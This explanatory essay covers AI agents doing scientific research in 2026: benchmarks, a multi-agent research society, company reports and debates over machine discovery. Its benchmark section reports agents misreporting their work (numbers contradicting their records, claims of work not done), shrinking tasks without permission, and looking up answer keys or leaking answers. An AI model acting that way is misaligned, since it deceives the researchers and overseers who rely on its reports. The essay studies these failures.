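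But a model trained on ratings can only learn the taste of the people who gave them. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey favoured probable and familiar ideas. Qualities such as novelty and feasibility also conflict. A version of the small model trained only on novelty chose the more feasible of two hypotheses between 41% and 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Somebody has to decide how much feasibility to give up for novelty, and a cancer charity and a theoretical physicist would decide differently. Bao and colleagues add that experts keep revising their standards, which is harder to learn from a fixed set of ratings.

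Most researchers may have little advantage over AI in choosing questions, since two reviewers agree on which paper is better only 61% of the time. Any human advantage probably lies with a few people like Erdős, whose questions proved valuable over decades. No survey captures that kind of judgement well, and a training signal that takes decades to arrive is of little use to a company.

In August 2026, after failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude chose for itself an easier target that number theorists cared about. In October, however, Astra reached the main theorem of *Improved bounds for non-vanishing transversals* only because the paper's author asked for it.

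## How do AI systems do on whole research projects?

After choosing a question, a researcher still has to plan the work, pick a method, run the analysis, notice what went wrong and decide when the result is good enough to publish. In 2026 several teams gave AI agents projects of this kind, nearly all of which needed only a computer. The agents wrote working code and complete papers, but these rarely met the standard of the scientists who set the question, often because the agents accepted their own faulty work. They did much better when a program scored every attempt.

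### Taking the instructions away

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents depend on instructions by giving them the same projects repeatedly with less and less guidance. Its 60 projects cover 11 fields, including mathematics, astronomy, medicine and robotics. Each project comes with data and a list of required outputs, which a program scores out of 100.

In one project, the agent receives recordings of a pattern that changes over time on a flat surface. It has to find a model that reproduces the pattern, predict how the pattern will change, and extract some physical quantities. At the first level of guidance, the instructions give the governing equation and a line-by-line recipe for solving it. The second level describes the type of equation and suggests suitable numerical methods. The third gives only the goal and the data. The fourth adds distractions, including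 chatter about sports and notes that suggest wrong models.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 pairs of a model and the harness that runs it.

| What the agent receives | Average of 18 pairs | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method and full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 | 40.7 |
| Goal, data and distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 | 42.4 |

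Agents scored 21.8 points lower on average without the procedure, and only another 2.5 points lower without the method as well. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents can usually choose a method but struggle to turn it into a complete procedure. Agents given the method but not the procedure used the most tokens, 59% more than agents with full instructions.

The full instructions for the pattern project, however, contain the equation, and finding an equation that fits the data is a large part of the science. The second level describes only the equation's ingredients. Some of the 21.8 points may therefore reflect failures to work out what was happening in the data, which is closer to scientific judgement than to programming. If many of the other projects work this way, the averages can't separate failures of judgement from failures of programming.

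The agents also lost about half the points even when the instructions told them exactly what to do, so most of them have trouble carrying out a known procedure. The strongest systems did better, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 11 points higher at the third level when run at its highest setting. Zhou and colleagues published the test in August, before GPT-6 Astra came out. The designers already know a reference result for every project, so the projects are very long closed-answer questions rather than open problems.

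### How errors build up

AstaBench, from the research institute Ai2, contains more than 2,400 problems on reading the literature, writing code, analysing data and carrying out whole projects. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led in April with 58.0% overall, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.9%. GPT-5.5 did best at coding and data analysis but fell behind Opus on whole projects. A Claude model graded those projects, so the gap may partly reflect bias towards Claude.

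In the earliest AstaBench results, from August 2025, the best agent completed roughly 60% to 70% of the steps in the hardest projects but finished only 3% of those projects without a mistake. Compounding errors can produce such a gap. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure spoils the project, then a project of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.65 and eight steps, that is about 3%.

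Better agents have the same problem with longer projects. An agent that gets 95% of steps right has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, and less than a 1% chance of completing 100.

Checking each step can greatly reduce errors. Suppose an agent gets 5% of attempts wrong and redoes a step whenever its check finds a mistake. Suppose also that the check catches 90% of mistakes and never rejects good work. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are wrong, and the check catches 45 of them. Of the 955 attempts that pass, 5 are wrong, so the error rate per accepted step falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

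| Check after each step | Chance of 20 steps without an error | Chance of 100 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| Catches half the mistakes | 59% | 7% |
| Catches 90% of mistakes | 90% | 59% |

This helps explain why mathematics has moved so fast. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on about 1.48 million definitions and lemmas. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the whole proof would have only about a 23% chance of being free of errors. Lean checks each one, so the length of the proof matters much less.

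The calculation ignores that researchers can often go back and repair an early mistake, which makes long projects easier than the formula implies. But it also ignores that an agent checking its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake, in which case running the check again won't catch it.

### Agents that pass their own checks

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 questions cover areas such as quantum computing and plasma physics. One is how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. The scientists also specified the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet, and the agents saw these in advance.

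Nine agents each wrote a paper on all 15 questions. They had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, a program restarted it to review its work, for up to five rounds.

None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 85 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not done. Only three agents had any papers pass the integrity check: Astra with 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four.

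The score of zero makes the agents look worse than they were. A paper had to satisfy every condition, and 128 papers lacked some required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Many journals would accept a paper without such a plan. On the scientific targets alone, 83 papers fell short, and the other 52 may have reached them. Astra met 83.6% of the scientists' conditions overall, but it also graded the papers, including its own. No human has written a paper on these questions, so nobody knows how often a scientist would meet every condition.

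The integrity failures are harder to excuse. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to look for the causes. In 58 runs, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote the failure down or carried on instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it shrank the task without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments.

An AI system's check of its own work can fail completely. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of settings at two problem sizes, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments left out all four groups at the smaller size. It then wrote a second program to confirm that everything had run, but that program took its list of experiments from the first, so it reported 41 of 41 complete. Comparing the list with the original plan would have revealed the gap, but the agent relied on the second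 program's result in every later review.

In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed the efficiency target and did worse than the existing method on all three new materials. It wrote up the paper anyway. Reporting a negative result is good practice, but the agent had no deadline and could have tried a different approach. Across an individual agent's 15 papers, Lee and colleagues found no relationship between the time it spent and the share of conditions it met.

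Agents also miss things in other people's work. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduced AARRI-Bench, 82 short tasks that resemble the work of a research intern. Researchers wrote them based on their own experience of tasks that are easy for people but that agents often fail. The best of 16 pairs of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.7 in a very simple harness, completed 68.3% of the tasks. The same model completed 64.6% and 62.2% in two more elaborate harnesses.

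In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript whose experimental results all end in the same decimal digits, a strong sign of fabrication. Almost every agent missed this and reported smaller flaws instead. Only Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness noticed, and the same model missed it in another harness. A second task tests whether an agent remembers which research directions a supervisor has already rejected. One agent submitted a rejected direction twice, in two different wordings.

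Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses, so the 68.3% doesn't measure how often agents fail at ordinary research work. Almost all the tasks also take less than ten minutes. But a research project includes many short tasks like these, and an agent that overlooks invented data at the start will base the rest of its analysis on that data, even if its later work is careful.

### A society of 936 agents

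*A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026) describes research by agents that checked one another. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that 936 agents across 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and exchanged 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created. The laboratories were real groups whose human operators provided the hardware, budgets and research topics. Maier (2026) adds in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the operators were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit the papers. The research was computational, and most experiments trained or examined small open-weight language models.

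Some of the agents' habits were better than those of many human scientists. About a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected one of their own claims before their paper came out. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents showed little of the human preference for publishing positive findings. Agents were also good at replication in the narrow sense of recomputing a result from saved data, and they reproduced every headline claim they tested this way.

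At a journal founded by one laboratory, AI referees that only read the text objected to a flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation, so this type of check does little to help an editor distinguish broken papers from corrected ones.

Running the code worked much better. When the referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. One program looked up the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own paper, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

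The agents were worse at interpreting correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an experiment with too little data will often miss a real effect. One group of agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

The study compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated both sets on a ten-point scale without being told who had written them. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) put the difference in novelty in its headline, though it is small on these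 ratings.

The difference in rigour came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings came from models that only read the text, and in a separate test all 21 set-ups of that kind failed a simple check that used scrambled text.

A second comparison found a much larger gap in novelty. It covered the agents' most popular subject, continual learning, which is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. A solution that beat the strongest existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the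 agents had built themselves.

This comparison is unfair to the agents because the human papers had all passed review at leading conferences, which select for novelty, while the agent studies had passed no comparable filter. The true gap is probably somewhere between the two comparisons. Giving agents more information about one another didn't close the gap. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader and explored less.

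### Research on AI itself

Machine-learning research suits agents better than most fields because the whole experiment runs on a computer and often returns a result within minutes or hours. In a simple example, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, an agent edits the code that trains a small model, runs it, and keeps the change only if the score improves (*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, 2026). Because the agent discards changes that don't help, a bad idea wastes only one short run.

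Agents have beaten people at several tasks of this kind. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list two from this year: speeding up the training of a small language model and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The tasks in TasteVal, where the best model matched human experts at choosing experiments, were also of this kind.

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how AI systems do on research when there is no score to improve. Earlier projects had sent AI-written papers to conference reviewers, and one of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored well enough in review to qualify for a workshop in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Acceptance also depends heavily on chance for many papers. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions,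 the results showed that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

In one test, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for specialised chips, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results, which they could judge in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

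The authors gave the agents' papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to what the human authors had tried. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again.

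The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of the reviewers recommended acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each agent finished with hours and more than half of its model budget left.

The checks worked here, unlike Claude Fable's faulty checker in Lee and colleagues' example, but the agents had no good response to them. The arithmetic of compounding errors assumes that an agent can redo a failed step with a fair chance of success. Checking won't help if the step is "find a better research design" and the agent has no better design to offer.

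Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that agents had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness produced nearly all the same failures, so the model or the harness probably wasn't the only cause. Stronger models have come out since.

### What the AI companies report

AI companies have large budgets and unreleased models, so their use of agents is useful evidence. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set its priorities and judge which ideas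 and results to pursue.

Two figures from September suggest how much research work AI systems do at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. According to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), Anthropic stated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. Agents may spend many of their days on experiments that no one would have paid a person to run, and any percentage of the work depends on how a company divides it into tasks.

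*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, where an agent watches a model in training for signs of trouble, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. Some of OpenAI's researchers use $23,000 worth of agent computing a day.

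The company's agents can do most of the days of work with a 46% success rate because researchers check their results. Without checks, an agent would complete five such tasks in a row, about two days' work for a person, only about 2% of the time. But a researcher who inspects each result and sends failures back will get a good one after about two attempts on average, if each attempt has the same chance of success. The company can therefore hand over much of its work to agents that would rarely finish a project alone, while its researchers spend more of their time judging results.

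## Can a system trained on past work find something new?

OpenAI's agents can do research for days because people pick out their good results. Several scholars think that current kinds of AI systems will keep needing this help. They argue that a model that learned by imitating existing work can repeat it or depart from it at random, but can't tell which departures are worth keeping. Versions of this argument rule out different things, and the events of 2026 weaken some of them much more than others.

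### Novelty that nobody recognises

In June 2026, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, argued that discovery is a cycle of variation, evaluation and selective retention (The Decoder, *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*). A system produces different candidates, tests them, and keeps the ones that work to build on. Evolution and the scientific method both follow this cycle.

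Sutton's claim covers only "ordinary" generative AI, meaning a model that learned from examples to produce similar outputs and doesn't evaluate its own output while running. He accepts that such a model can produce new things, but it can't tell which are good, so a good new idea has no better chance of surviving than a bad one: "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost". In this sense, a model that writes one correct new proof among thousands of wrong ones has discovered nothing until a person or a program recognises the proof.

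Sutton regards several existing systems as capable of true discovery, including AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming. These systems evaluate their output with something outside the text generator, such as a proof checker or software tests. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore do not contradict his claim. GPT-6 Astra could run its attempts at Erdős's problem 1 through Lean, and Claude used 13 subagents to check its August argument about the zeta function.

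One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, replied that the claim hardly applies to current models, because developers already build evaluation into training by rewarding verifiably correct answers. Sutton's distinction is also less clear when current models run, because a reasoning model often tries an approach, notices that it fails on a simple case and starts again before it answers. This is a form of evaluation, but an unreliable one, as the lenient self-checks in Lee and colleagues' study showed.

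Retention is the part of the cycle that current models most clearly lack. Astra's connection strengths didn't change when it disproved the conjecture in problem 1, so a new session would start without the idea. The published proof preserved it, and Costa then used it on a related question. Similarly, Levent Alpöge read OpenAI's October result about a determinant, remembered Stepanov's method, and connected the result to the Riemann hypothesis. Sutton wants agents to retain and reuse ideas themselves. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, and his opinion is that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

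### How search and selection get past the training data

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing from those probabilities, rather than by choosing from a stored list of answers. Every sequence has a probability above zero, including sequences that nobody has ever written.

Suppose a proof of an open problem depends on four unusual decisions, and a model makes each one only one time in ten because other choices are more common in the literature it learned from. If the decisions are independent, the model writes the proof about once in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 tries. A single try will almost certainly fail, but 30,000 tries have about a 95% chance of producing the proof at least once, because the chance that they all fail is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

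On average, the correct answer appears three times, among 29,997 wrong answers that may look just as convincing. Picking it out requires a very reliable checker. A judge that wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred would pass about 300 of them along with the three good ones, while Lean would pass only the three.

Developers can then train the model further on the proofs that passed, which makes the decisions behind them more common. If each decision now comes up one time in three instead of one in ten, the proof appears about once in 81 tries, and about 240 tries give a 95% chance of finding it.

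That problem is already solved, so the extra training is useful for other problems that need the same decisions. Before that training, a harder proof that depends on eight of these decisions would have appeared once in 100 million tries, and the model would have needed 300 million tries for a 95% chance of finding it. Afterwards, the proof appears about once in 6,561 tries, and 20,000 tries are enough for the same chance. The original literature may contain nothing like this proof. The model finds it by imitating its own rare successes instead of the average of what people wrote, and it can repeat the process from the new starting point.

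AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a real case with the same odds. One part of the program had learned to predict human moves. In the second game, it estimated the chance that a human would play the move now known as move 37 at about one in 10,000. Another part estimated the chance of winning from each position, and after searching ahead the program played the move anyway and won the game. Yates thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be the equivalent moment for mathematics.

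Strictly speaking, training of this kind only concentrates a model on parts of what it could already produce, as a Hacker News commenter objected. But that limit excludes very little, because even a program that types at random from 50 symbols could produce any given 1,000-character proof, with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ per try. The number of tries needed matters more. Imitation reduces it from hopeless to merely large, and training on successes can reduce it further to a practical number.

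The process does stall when there are no successes to learn from. If a proof needs 12 decisions and the system has a one-in-ten chance of getting each right, it would find the proof about once in a trillion tries, so no practical search would produce an example to train on. Astra's repeated attempts at Bloom's Erdős problems suggest how sharply the odds can fall from one problem to the next. It solved two of the problems every time but never solved most of the others.

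Breaking a proof into parts makes it much easier to find. If a checker could recognise each half of the eight-decision proof separately, 30,000 tries at each half would give a 90% chance of finding both, instead of 300 million tries at the whole proof. But Lean can confirm only that an intermediate statement is true, not that the proof needs it, so a person or a model still has to guess which statements are worth proving. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge made one such guess when he chose the simplified setting to work from, and Claude made another when it proposed the length of the chain of theta lifts.

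### Where the standard comes from

The checker stays the same throughout this process, so more rounds of training make a model better at writing proofs that Lean accepts but do not favor proofs that people can follow. Lean accepted Alpöge's 17 million lines, but people who wanted an explanation from the proof complained that it gave none.

Selection can produce some new standards. If developers reward a model for solving many problems, it may learn to look for definitions that make many of them easier, even though nobody rewarded it directly for finding definitions. These standards depend on a judgment about which problems are worth solving, and so far people have made that judgment.

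Training a judge on ratings, as Bao and colleagues did with their survey of scientists, doesn't remove the dependence, because people supplied the ratings. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), a version of the same work, also analyzes 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, claims of no effect became much rarer and the range of ideas narrowed, which may be what happens when imitation goes on without much selection. The timing is consistent with scientists picking up the models' habits, but other changes in publishing over the same years could have had the same effect.

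### Kepler and the eight arcminutes

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent much of his career studying gravitational-wave physicists, thinks deciding on standards is a large part of science. His September 2026 essay, *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, begins with BACON, a 1980s program credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

BACON followed two simple rules. It divided one column of numbers by another if they rose together, and multiplied them if one rose while the other fell. Given each planet's distance from the Sun (D, with the Earth's distance as 1) and the time it takes to orbit (P, in years), these rules quickly lead to one of Kepler's laws.

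| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

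Collins objects that somebody had already cleaned the data, whereas Kepler had to work out what the data were. One of Kepler's early models for Mars used a circular orbit and disagreed with some of Tycho Brahe's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Kepler gave up the circle because he decided that Brahe could not have been so far out, a judgment that a table of distances and periods does not record.

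Collins distinguishes closed spaces, such as games or sets of clean data, from research in which scientists are still deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces that people haven't made, and even some that people couldn't. He counts mathematics as a closed space, along with most of molecular biology, which he calls "hypernormal" science because researchers no longer disagree about its basic entities and mostly need to explore more of them.

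Collins argues that, outside closed spaces, intelligence belongs to groups rather than to individual brains. No single speaker controls English, and people learn it by living among those who use it. Specialists likewise learn their field's language by working with one another, and when they meet something unforeseen, they have to invent new language for it together. Language models learn from text that such groups have already produced, so on this account their training comes after the most important step, the invention of new language.

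In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper in their field. The physicists relied on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without writing it down, and much of it came from talking to colleagues. A system that had only read the literature would have missed much of the basis for their decision.

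This is good evidence that current models lack access, but a laboratory could provide it by letting a model read its messages, listen to its meetings and follow its experiments for years. Collins himself answers "Not yet" to the question of whether machines can reproduce human intelligence. This is a weaker claim than the one in the magazine's introduction to his essay, that AI without such involvement can never make a genuine discovery. If intelligence belongs to groups, groups of AI agents might also develop some of it. The 936 agents that wrote papers for one another were an early attempt, though most of their work studied language models using methods that people had already established.

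The category of hypernormal science also makes the argument harder to test, because after an AI system succeeds in a field, a defender can say the field was a closed space all along. Collins avoids this problem for molecular biology by naming it as hypernormal in advance, and critics could hold him to a similar list of fields he thinks are still open.

Kepler is also used to argue the opposite. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Terence Tao whose first part is titled "Kepler was a high temperature LLM". Raising a language model's temperature makes it choose unlikely words more often. Kepler tried many strange ideas, including one that fitted the five regular solids, such as the cube, between the planets' orbits. He then used Brahe's observations to decide which to discard. On this reading he was working through Sutton's cycle, with Brahe's data as the checker.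 Both accounts are partly right, because Kepler could use the data to reject the circle only after he had decided to trust the eight-arcminute discrepancy.

### The jump to a new axiom

*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that language models are limited in abduction, which means inventing a cause that would explain a single surprising fact. The paper grants that they have mastered deduction, which goes from rules to their consequences, and induction, which finds patterns in many examples. But it calls them "structurally incapable" of the jump to a new axiom that scientific invention needs. Its main example is Einstein's thought experiments, because they connected abstract symbols with physical sensation where no relevant text existed.

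A system trained on past work can still generate some new ideas. To explain a surprising fact, it could propose many possible causes and deduce which of them would produce that fact, and models can do both. The argument that they can't find something new is stronger when the explanation needs a concept that is very hard to express in existing terms, because a model would be very unlikely to produce it by chance. Training a model only on texts from before 1911 would test whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did, but nobody has done this with a strong enough model.

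In mathematics, some experts already see the kind of novelty that the paper denies. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, wrote in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (September 2026) that the systems he works with were "already producing beautiful new ideas" that went well beyond quick calculation. This was his impression as a user, and judgements of beauty are hard to check, but Dana Moshkovitz came to a similar view of the code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

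Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the same case about abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that his remedy is to give agents simulated worlds where they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable, and watch what happens. A simulation could show that a person in a falling lift feels weightless, which was Einstein's starting point. It would be much less useful for testing Einstein's finished theory. If its makers build in Newton's laws, the simulated Mercury will follow the orbit those laws predict, without the small discrepancy that Einstein explained. Sutton is sceptical of simulators for a related reason. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting itself against the real world.

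### Forecasts that were too slow

Predictions about AI and mathematics give some idea of how far to trust arguments like these. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems, and Tao expected the problems to remain hard for AI for at least several years. Twenty-two months later, Astra solved all but one of the unpublished problems in the hardest tier.

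According to the summary on Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of the benchmark. Together, they had solved 57% of it at least once. Much of that apparent ceiling may be due to faulty problems that Epoch AI later corrected or deleted.

The forecasts for famous open problems were further off. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, surveyed 339 experts in research, industry and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* puts the panel's figure for 2030 at 20%. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who earned that title through very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster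 Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports their estimate for another Millennium problem being solved in 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, and Mowshowitz record what users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, November 2025 | 60% chance of a Millennium problem by 2040, 20% by 2030 | An OpenAI model proved blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 |
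| Superforecasters, 2026 | 10% chance of another Millennium problem by the end of the year | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis settled in the 2040s | The same |
| Metaculus, days before the proof | Riemann hypothesis settled in 2035 | The same |
| Tao, October 2026 | People and AI might make further progress on it around 2050 | The same, five weeks later |

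An event given a 20% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. But if the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given the first ten months only about 4%. The forecasts in the table also all erred in the same direction, which suggests a shared mistake rather than bad luck.

Not every forecast did badly. In November 2025, Metaculus users answering a question from isinlor (2020) gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. In June, the median forecast on another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. That question counts only a proof that an AI produces independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes, so the Riemann proof doesn't settle it.

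AI models made the same mistake. After the announcement, someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest error was failing to suspect from the question that the proof might already exist.

Tao's forecast is more instructive because he is not a habitual sceptic. In September 2024 he compared using an OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), published by OpenAI, reports that by March 2026 he was calling the current models "ready for primetime". His October lecture at Caltech was originally scheduled for May, and he notes that recent events had changed it significantly. Although Tao follows the field closely and had often revised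 his views, he still underestimated progress over the next two months.

### Claims that came too early

People also made premature claims about machine discovery long before language models existed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. None had done so by 1968.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open if he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had usefully found published solutions that he hadn't seen, but it had not solved the problems itself. Weil deleted the post.

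In June 2025, *We'll Be Arguing for Years*, a commentary from the policy institute RAND, found no example of a language model turning its training data into a new concept. It illustrated this kind of discovery with August Kekulé's daydream of a snake eating its own tail, which led him to the ring structure of benzene. Earlier that year, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had suggested that the company's o3 and o4-mini models were beginning to produce new scientific ideas.

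These claims were wrong at the time, but they became outdated almost as quickly as the pessimistic ones. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture seven months after Weil's post. The RAND title has held up better, because mathematicians are still arguing about which of this year's results contain a new concept.

### Which claims failed

Most of the failed predictions said that a particular problem or benchmark would remain too hard for AI for a long time. People made them because it seemed natural to infer that a problem generations of experts had failed to solve must require something AI lacks. Tao's March remark about what the Riemann hypothesis would need is an example. The new type of mathematics he mentioned hasn't turned up in the proof so far, though Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough to judge yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

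A problem can defeat people for reasons that don't much affect a machine. Zador points out that every theorem follows from the axioms, so proving one is a search, which favours a system that has read widely. Some people responded to the Riemann proof by saying the problem must have been easier than expected. Häggström considers this mostly a way of avoiding the conclusion that AI has become very capable. He quotes Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who granted the point but added that finding far more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too. People who give this response also can't cite a problem's difficulty as a reason to predict that AI will fail, if that difficulty becomes known only once somebody solves the problem.

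Claims about the conditions for discovery have held up better. Sutton argues that discovery depends on whether a system can evaluate what it produces, and Collins argues that it depends on whether scientists have already agreed on what counts as a result. The mathematics of 2026 met both conditions, so it could not have refuted either claim. It gives Sutton some support, since progress was fastest where a checker existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, concluded from the Riemann proof that its methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". Williams concedes that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

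Daniel Litt suggested in January that AI's mathematical ability could remain jagged for a long time, very strong at some tasks and weak at similar ones, and that still looks right. In October, Tao (2026) described AI in the slides for *Math 2.0* as inadequate at tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. He also said that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even with massive computing.

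In a paper released in October, Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences said it expects human expertise to remain essential for identifying promising questions, providing key ideas and judging the reliability of AI's results (Tao, 2026, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*). The claim about key ideas was already doubtful, because most of OpenAI's October results had come from a single prompt. Three weeks later Alpöge published the Riemann proof and credited one of its central ideas to Claude. For results in Lean, a program now does most of the work of judging reliability. The Academy's claim about promising questions is better supported, since people had posed nearly all the problems that AI solved.

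## Why has AI advanced less in physics and laboratory science than in mathematics?

Nearly all the AI results that surprised forecasters in 2026 were in mathematics and theoretical computer science. AI has so far produced nothing in physics, chemistry or biology comparable to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although many scientists in those fields use it every day. The main reason seems to be that an idea about the physical world is much harder to check than a proof. Laboratory work also relies on unwritten know-how, and its pace is limited by how fast cells grow or furnaces heat.

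### Open problems in theoretical physics

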